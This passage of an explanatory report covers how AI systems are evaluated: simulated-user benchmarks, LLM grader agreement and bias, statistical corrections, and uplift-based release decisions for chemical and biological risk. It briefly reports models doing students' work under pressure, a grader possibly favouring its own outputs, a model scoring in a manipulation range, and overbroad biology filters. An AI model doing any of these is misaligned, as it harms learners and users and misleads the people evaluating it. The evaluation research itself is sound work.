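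The simulated users were also meant to draw out failures, not only to be realistic. Each had a hidden instruction to draw out a particular failure and had to apply pressure at set points. In one example, a learner can't decide between a design course and a programming course and wants the model to choose. In the third message, the learner mentions an approaching enrollment deadline. These set points made repeated conversations more alike. When the researchers ran the same scenarios several times, the rate of disagreement between runs over which planned topics came up was 6.1 percent with the set points and 18.9 percent without them.

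The models showed the desirable behaviors in 68.7 percent of tests and avoided the harmful ones in 53.1 percent. They did worst on learning, where they avoided harmful behaviors, such as doing a student's work, in only 16.3 percent of tests. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues caution that the tests put the models under pressure, so the results don't show how often a model fails in ordinary use. Every model failed every time on one set of seven harmful behaviors, and the researchers want to check the scoring before they attribute those failures to the models.

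ImpactBench measures what models do, not how they affect the people who use them. It doesn't test students without the model, so it can't show whether they learn less when a model writes their essays, and six messages are too few to reveal emotional dependence. The researchers recommend combining the benchmark with evidence from real users.

### Agreement between graders and people

These 48,540 conversations are too many for a panel of experts to judge, so ImpactBench uses an automated grader, GPT-5.6 Luna. Evaluators usually measure how often a grader agrees with people before relying on it, but the agreement rate alone can be misleading.

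Suppose a company wants to know how often its chatbot gives risky advice. An automated grader reads 10,000 conversations and flags 12 percent. People then check 300 of the conversations, chosen at random, without seeing the grader's labels. In this invented case, the results are:

| | Grader flagged | Grader did not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 21 | 6 | 27 |
| People did not flag | 21 | 252 | 273 |
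| Total | 42 | 258 | 300 |

The grader and the people agree on 273 conversations, or 91 percent. But a grader that never flagged anything would also agree with people 91 percent of the time, because people flagged only 27 conversations. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If people flag 9 percent of conversations and the grader independently flags 14 percent, they will agree by chance on 0.09 × 0.14 + 0.91 × 0.86 = 79.5 percent of them. With observed agreement of 91 percent, kappa is therefore (0.91 − 0.795) / (1 − 0.795), or 0.56. For the grader that flags nothing, kappa is 0. By a common convention, anything above 0.6 is "substantial" agreement.

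Evaluators should first use the same formula to measure agreement between two people, because no grader can match all the experts if they disagree on a label. Four or five outside experts judged the same conversations for four of ImpactBench's behaviors. Depending on the behavior, pairs of experts agreed between 44 and 73 percent of the time, and they agreed least on whether a model had guided a learner step by step. The grader agreed with the majority verdict more often, 83.3 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.67. A majority vote evens out differences between individual experts, but it can also hide their uncertainty about what the behavior is.

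Automated graders can also give different verdicts on the same conversation. When GPT-5.6 Luna judged 240 conversations three times each, its verdicts matched for 82.5 percent of them.

Agreement also depends on how hard the cases are. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) used GPT-5.4 mini to judge which of two simulated users was more like the original person. The grader agreed with the researchers' labels in 80.5 percent of pairs when its two scores differed by one point, and in 97.4 percent when they differed by three or more. The researchers left out pairs with equal scores, which were presumably the hardest. High agreement on clear cases therefore gives little assurance that a grader can reliably compare two similar models.

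### Typical biases

The errors also tend to favor certain kinds of answers. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) lists known preferences for longer answers, confident answers, answers in a particular position and the grader's own answers. The last preference could be a problem for ImpactBench, because its grader, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the ten models graded. Luna and a related model, GPT-5.6 Terra, got the two highest scores. Those scores may be accurate, and a second grader from another company would help to check them.

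In Zhou's study, GPT-5.1 gave the customer service agent much higher ratings for human-likeness than the people who had talked to it did, and higher ratings for willingness to use it again. It was slightly stricter than people in judging whether the agent had completed the task.

Graders that follow fixed rules have problems too. τ-bench uses a program that compares the final state of the database with the expected one. People judged the task successful in 70.6 percent of the conversations that the program marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33 percent of those it passed. The program may be right in some of these cases, since a customer can believe that the agent booked the right flight when it didn't. But later audits also found mistakes in some of the tasks.

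Arawjo's simulations show that it is unsafe to run statistics on automated scores as if people had given them, which researchers often do after reporting high agreement with people. On rating scales, the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range usually called "almost perfect". For yes-or-no labels, higher kappa reduced the risk, but a grader with a kappa of 0.81 could still produce false positives about 37 percent of the time instead of the intended 5 percent.

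Suppose a grader slightly favors long answers, and one of two equally good chatbots writes longer ones. Noise in the grader's scores may hide this preference, but if the scores are otherwise accurate, it shows up as a statistically significant difference between the chatbots.

### Correcting many automated labels with a few human ones

The company in the example could ignore the grader and use only the 300 human labels, which give 9 percent. Or it could use them to measure the grader's error and correct the result from all 10,000 conversations. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general form of this correction, building on older methods from survey research. For an average, it is

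corrected estimate = automated average over all cases + average of (human − automated) over the checked cases

The grader flagged 12 percent of all conversations. In the checked sample, the grader flagged 14 percent and people flagged 9 percent, a difference of 5 points. Subtracting those 5 points from 12 percent gives a corrected estimate of 7 percent.

This figure is lower than the people's 9 percent because of chance in the sampling. The grader flagged 14 percent of the sample but only 12 percent of all the conversations, which suggests that the sample contained a slightly higher share of risky conversations than the full set.

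The variance of the estimate is

variance = s²(human − automated) / n + s²(automated) / N

where n is the number of checked cases, N is the number of automated labels, and s² is the variance of the quantity in brackets. The 95 percent interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this variance. The formula treats the two samples as independent, and when the 300 come from the 10,000, the overlap is small enough to ignore.

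The first term depends on the rates of 9 and 14 percent and on how often people and the grader disagreed about individual conversations. They disagreed on 27 of the 300, or 9 percent, so the variance of the differences is 0.09 − 0.05² = 0.0875. For the second term, the variance of the grader's labels is 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.1056. The total is 0.0875/300 + 0.1056/10,000, or about 0.0003, which gives a margin of 3.4 points.

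Nearly all of that comes from the first term. Checking more conversations by hand would therefore narrow the interval, but grading a million instead of 10,000 would barely change it.

The margin is also slightly wider than the 3.2 points from using the human labels alone, so the simple correction hasn't gained anything here. If the grader had flagged all 27 conversations that people flagged, plus 15 others, the margin would have been 2.5 points.

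A refined version makes better use of a mediocre grader. People flagged half of the conversations that the grader flagged (21 of 42) and 2.3 percent of those it didn't (6 of 258). The grader flagged 12 percent of all 10,000 conversations, so applying these rates to the full set gives 0.12 × 50 + 0.88 × 2.3, or about 8 percent. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that for yes-or-no labels and large samples, this method is equivalent to the best-tuned form of prediction-powered inference.

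| Method | Estimate | 95 percent margin |
|---|---|---|
| Grader alone, 10,000 conversations | 12% | ±0.6 points |
| People alone, 300 conversations | 9% | ±3.2 points |
| Simple correction | 7% | ±3.4 points |
| Refined correction | 8% | ±2.7 points |

The grader alone has by far the smallest margin, but it surrounds the wrong number. The other three estimates are consistent with one another.

Arawjo gives a formula for how many human labels the combined data are worth:

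effective sample = n / [1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)]

Here ρ is the correlation between the human and automated labels. In the example, ρ² is 0.33, so the effective sample is about 444. The grader's 10,000 labels are worth about as much as 144 more human labels. Arawjo advises aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and advises against using the grader if ρ² is below 0.2.

### When the correction fails

The correction requires people to check a random sample of cases. Suppose the company's staff review only conversations the grader has flagged. They would reject half of the flags, so the average difference would be −50 points and the corrected estimate would be 12 − 50 = −38 percent. That is impossible, so the mistake would be easy to notice. If they instead checked only conversations that customers had complained about, the estimate could be just as wrong but look believable.

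The cases that people check also have to come from the same population as the cases that only the grader scores. If people check conversations from March and the company updates its chatbot in April, the grader may make different mistakes on the April conversations.

A subtler mistake is to read the 27 disagreements, rewrite the grader's prompt, and then use the same 300 conversations to calculate the correction. The grader will do better on those conversations than on the other 9,700, so the correction will be too small. Arawjo recommends tuning the grader on a separate set and compares tuning it on the same set to p-hacking, the practice of adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant result.

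With very few human labels, the intervals become unreliable. Arawjo suggests at least 30 labels per condition, with 15 as the absolute minimum. For rare harms, even 30 is far too few, because people would probably flag none of the 30. When a study compares two chatbots, people need to check conversations from both, because the grader may favor one.

The corrected figure estimates what the human raters would have said about all 10,000 conversations, so the correction can't fix mistakes in their labels. If the raters don't recognize a dangerous combination of medicines, the corrected figure will be wrong too.

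### Applying the correction to simulated users

Researchers could correct simulated users in the same way, by running them on every task and having people do a random sample of the tasks. They could then use Arawjo's formula to judge roughly whether the simulated users are worth including. The trained ChatBench user had a correlation of 0.63 with people using GPT-4o, so ρ² is about 0.4. If people answered 100 questions and the simulated user answered many more, the estimate would be about as precise as if people had answered 166.

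The model's free-text benchmark score is an even easier predictor to obtain. With its correlation of 0.49, the same 100 questions would give about as much precision as 132 questions tested with people alone. For Llama, the equivalent would be about 173 questions with the simulated user and 159 with the benchmark score, so the simulated user would add little beyond the benchmark. For naming medical conditions, the results from Bean's simulated patients were almost unrelated to those from real ones, so adding them would barely change the precision of the human sample.

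## Using benchmark and human evidence together in a release decision

Developers can run benchmarks on every new model before deciding whether to release it, but a trial with people costs more and may take months. They therefore usually screen all models with benchmarks and run human studies only when a score comes near a level of concern.

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for a model that doesn't advance the capability frontier, because they would be unlikely to change its assessment. Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, may be such a model, since Anthropic judged it less capable than its leading models.

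### What low and high scores can establish

Suppose that 10 of every 100 new models would give novices dangerous uplift. A benchmark flags 9 of those 10, but also 30 of the 90 harmless ones. Of the 61 models it doesn't flag, one (about 2 percent) is dangerous. Of the 39 it flags, 9 (23 percent) are dangerous. A low score is therefore fairly reassuring, while a high score is a good reason to run a trial, even though the model is still more likely to be harmless.

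This reassurance depends on the benchmark catching nearly all dangerous models, and evaluators rarely know whether it does. The reassurance is most plausible when the harm requires the skill being tested and the evaluators have drawn out the model's best performance. Even then, a person may supply what the model lacks. In ChatBench, users sometimes correctly answered questions that the model alone almost always got wrong.

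Anthropic ran three automated tests of whether Mythos 5.1 could help someone make a known biological weapon. The table gives the results and the thresholds for concern that the company had set.

| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Level of concern |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | 0.81 and 0.87 | Above 0.80 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.58 | 0.221, the experts' average |
| Designing DNA that evades suppliers' safety screening | Met all criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens | All 10 pathogens |

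The low score on DNA design can't rule out much. Anthropic warns that the automatic scoring may reject designs that would work and accept some that wouldn't, and it plans to drop the test.

Refusals can also make a score misleadingly low. Anthropic took several of its scores from an earlier version of the model that had no safeguards against harmful requests, and even that version occasionally refused or underperformed.

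The high scores show what the model can do alone, but not what a novice could do with it. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, people did no better with models than without them on long virology problems, though only 15 people attempted them. On a test of covert influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range Anthropic associates with harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and its targets were simulated people.

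The virology questions also can't help a developer screen new models for a trial if every one scores above the level of concern. Two earlier models, Mythos 5 and Opus 5, scored more than twice the experts' average too. Their order depends on the version of the test. Opus 5 led by 0.59 to 0.56 on the old version, while Mythos 5 led by 0.59 to 0.55 on the new one.

### Using the benchmark as a stand-in for uplift

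Developers could avoid many trials if benchmark scores reliably predicted uplift. Doctors similarly use blood pressure as a stand-in for stroke risk, because many trials have found that drugs that lower blood pressure also prevent strokes. A correlation alone would not have been enough, since a drug might lower blood pressure without preventing strokes.

For AI, the equivalent evidence would come from trials of several models on the same human task. If models with higher scores consistently gave people more uplift, researchers could fit a line:

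uplift = a + b × benchmark score

Suppose four models score 30, 45, 60 and 75 on a benchmark and raise novices' success rate by 2, 5, 8 and 11 percentage points. A line through these points has a slope of 0.2, so a fifth model that scores 85 should raise the success rate by 13 points. Researchers would then test that prediction in a new trial and do the same for other tasks, where the slope might differ.

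This takes many participants. If each of the four trials had 200 people per arm and 5 percent of the control arm succeeded, the 95 percent interval for the slope would run from about 0.04 to 0.36. After 1,600 participants, researchers would know that uplift tends to rise with the score, but a 10-point gain on the benchmark could correspond to anywhere from 0.4 to 3.6 points of extra uplift.

Existing studies fall well short of this. ChatBench measured uplift with only two models, and the models' scores on individual questions poorly predicted how much people improved. Anthropic's virology planning trials compared three models, but participants made more critical errors with Opus 4.6 than with the older Opus 4.5. Paskov and colleagues conclude from earlier research that benchmarks alone poorly predict real-world effects.

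Even a well-tested relationship between benchmark scores and uplift could stop holding. A developer might train a model on material similar to the benchmark, which would raise its score without making it more useful to a novice. Uplift could also level off once users are limited mainly by their ability to describe a problem or carry out the advice. A benchmark can therefore support a guess about whether uplift has risen or fallen, but not yet a reliable estimate of how much.

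### How Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.1

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published frameworks that tie safeguards to evaluation results. As Paskov and colleagues note, the European Union's AI Act also requires evaluations of the most advanced models, while laws in California and New York require developers to report safety evaluations publicly. Anthropic is a useful case because it has published results from both human uplift trials and benchmarks.

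Its policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers significant help for people with basic technical training who want to make a known weapon, and CB-2 covers replacing the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

For CB-1, Anthropic acts on the screening results without waiting for a trial to confirm them. In 2025 it put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with basic scientific training. It treats Mythos 5.1 as having crossed CB-1 too, although it admits this is hard to establish. Once the safeguards are in place, a trial that confirmed the risk might not change the decision. But without a trial, the company doesn't learn how large the uplift is, which affects how strong the safeguards need to be.

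The judgment that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 relies heavily on human experts. They tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model, then rated its uplift from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No one gave it a 4, but the chemists' ratings show how much a small panel's verdict can depend on its members.

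Anthropic also had five biologists with doctorates work with specialists in using language models. The teams had 16 hours to plan a defense against an imagined crop disease. Two of the five teams included experts in plant disease. The expert teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Anthropic concludes that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise.

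The results don't include a team working without the model, so they don't rule out that the gap between generalists and experts would have been small on this task anyway. Seven of nine participants rated the task impossible without the model, but they were guessing. The developers in METR's first trial similarly guessed whether AI had sped them up, and they were wrong. By contrast, the contents of the card Anthropic published for Mythos Preview in April 2026 list two uplift trials.

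In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the same kind of evidence in the system card for the next model. Graders estimated that it would take 15 working days to reproduce the teams' plans without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5, but no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2 but wants to know what higher number would have crossed the threshold.

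It has become harder for an outsider to tell which results would stop a release. According to *Section 2*, the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on thresholds that a model either crosses or doesn't, and more on overall risk. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) then updated the thresholds for new weapons and for automated AI research. An overall judgment can take account of safeguards and conflicting evidence, which a single cutoff can't. But if a company doesn't specify in advance which results would stop a release, it can interpret almost any result as acceptable.

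Judgments about automated research are also uncertain. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed its threshold partly because AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's AI progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Mowshowitz reports that METR put the speed-up at about 1.9 times, and possibly as high as 3. This estimate is too uncertain and too close to 2 to establish whether the pace has doubled.

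Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other AI developers move faster.

### When a trial reports too late

A trial may also finish after the model has been replaced. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 came out on September 1, 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced their successors on November 9. An eight-week trial that started on the day of the first release would have ended on October 27, leaving 13 days to analyze the results before the announcement. Recruiting people and designing the tasks would have taken more time.

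Anthropic partly avoids the problem by comparing each model with a recent one. Three weeks after Mythos 5.1, it kept Opus 5.5 under the same biological safeguards because the two models differed only modestly and shared several weaknesses. This is reasonable for one release but risky over several, because small gains can add up unnoticed. In June, Anthropic had called its decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Mythos 5.1 then showed modest gains over Mythos 5, and Mowshowitz describes the results for Mythos 5.2 as another modest improvement. Evaluators should therefore also compare each new model with a fixed older one.

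Experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested several ways to get evidence sooner or keep it useful for longer. One was for organizations to share a standard set of tasks, so that each new trial would need only new participants. The savings could be large, but the organizations would have to agree on which tasks represent the risk. A fixed set also covers only some routes to a harmful outcome, and it becomes less useful if the tasks leak into training data or participants can find the answers online. Each trial would still need its own control arm, because people's skills and ordinary search tools keep changing.

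Developers could also store the exact version of a model used in a trial so that researchers could test it beside a new one months later. The developer would then have to keep the old model running and give outsiders access to it. For misuse studies, the developer may have to use a secure facility to protect a version that has no safeguards.

A phased rollout that uses customers still waiting for access as a control group costs less than a separate trial. But it delays access for some people, and its results arrive only after the first group has the model, so they can inform a decision to expand the release but not the decision to begin it. It is also of little use for measuring weapons risk, since attackers don't report their results. Anthropic already gives vetted organizations access to Mythos before or instead of the general public, but it chooses them for their work, so comparing them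 with other customers would be a poor measure of the effect of access.

The quickest remedy, which the Los Alamos pilot study recommended, is to turn a completed trial into a benchmark and run it on each new model. This takes little work once someone has examined the participants' chats and notebooks, as Rodriguez and colleagues did for the laboratory trial of 2025, but it updates only the estimate of the model's contribution. Evaluators have to assume that people would describe their problems and follow advice much as they did in the original trial. A small new trial every few models could test that assumption.

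Late trial results do less damage when a developer can change a model's safeguards after release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can release it with strict safeguards, conduct a trial and then loosen or tighten them. It can't do this after publishing the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, because it can't recall the copies. The evidence before publishing weights therefore has to be stronger, and it has to allow for users getting better at working with the model over several years, which a trial of today's novices doesn't measure.

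### What developers should report

Outsiders can judge a release decision only if they know how the developer produced the evidence. An expert told Paskov and colleagues that system cards often don't reveal whether participants in an uplift study had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or made detailed plans. Three of the 16 studies covered in those interviews were not expected to be published, for commercial or security reasons.

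McCaslin and colleagues developed STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, with advice from 23 experts. Under the standard, developers should explain which threat each test relates to and which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability. They should also report the number of questions, the scoring method, the exact model version, which safeguards were on, and how much the scores varied between runs. If experts graded the answers, developers should report how closely the experts agreed. If a model graded them, developers should state whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or other automated graders.

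STREAM also covers how developers get from results to a decision. They should state what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong, whether they decided this in advance, how long they had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed. Clearly stating what would prove the conclusion wrong would meet Mowshowitz's objection. But McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM rates the quality of reporting, so a weak benchmark can still get a good score if the developer describes it fully.

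STREAM offers only preliminary advice on human studies, in an appendix. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, published in May 2026, covers such studies in 33 guidelines, which can be used to plan new trials, judge old ones and begin developing formal standards. The guidelines cover the four kinds of validity and add a principle of openness, which calls for enough detail for others to repeat the analysis. Researchers should also specify the people, task, setting and AI system to which a result applies. This would make it harder for a developer to cite a trial of an old model as evidence about a new one without explaining why the result should carry over.

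### How strong the evidence needs to be

The guidelines' 0.005 significance threshold for novel claims comes from a 2018 proposal by Benjamin and colleagues. Suppose researchers test 100 possible effects of AI, of which 10 are real, in trials with 80 percent power. On average, they will detect 8 of the real effects. At the usual 0.05 threshold, they will also get about 4.5 false positives from the other 90, so 36 percent of their findings will be wrong. At 0.005, they will get about 0.45 false positives, and about 5 percent of their findings will be wrong. This is a strong argument for the stricter threshold in a field with few replications, although each trial needs about 70 percent more people to keep the same power.

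A release decision is different because waiting for strong evidence can itself be dangerous. If safeguards cost C and would prevent a loss of L, and the probability that the model would otherwise cause the loss is p, they are worth having when

p × L > C

If the loss from harm is 50 times the cost of the safeguards, a developer should use them whenever the probability of harm is above 2 percent. Such a low probability would not count as proof of harm under any significance test. Anthropic followed this logic when it applied safeguards to Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out uplift.

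Precaution also has drawbacks, mainly for people with legitimate questions. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the company later cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms, while still blocking riskier subjects such as virology. Such a large cut suggests the original filters had blocked a lot of harmless work. If C is high, weak evidence of harm may justify only narrow safeguards.

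The stricter threshold and the case for precaution conflict less when the claim is that a model is safe. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the 95 percent interval for the main outcome included the possibility that models made novices up to 2.6 times as likely to succeed. A 99.5 percent interval, which corresponds to the 0.005 threshold, would extend to about 4.4 times. A developer citing the trial as proof of low uplift would therefore have a weaker case under the stricter standard. It is consistent to require strong evidence that uplift is small while acting on weaker evidence that it may be large, when a missed danger would do much more harm than unnecessary safeguards.
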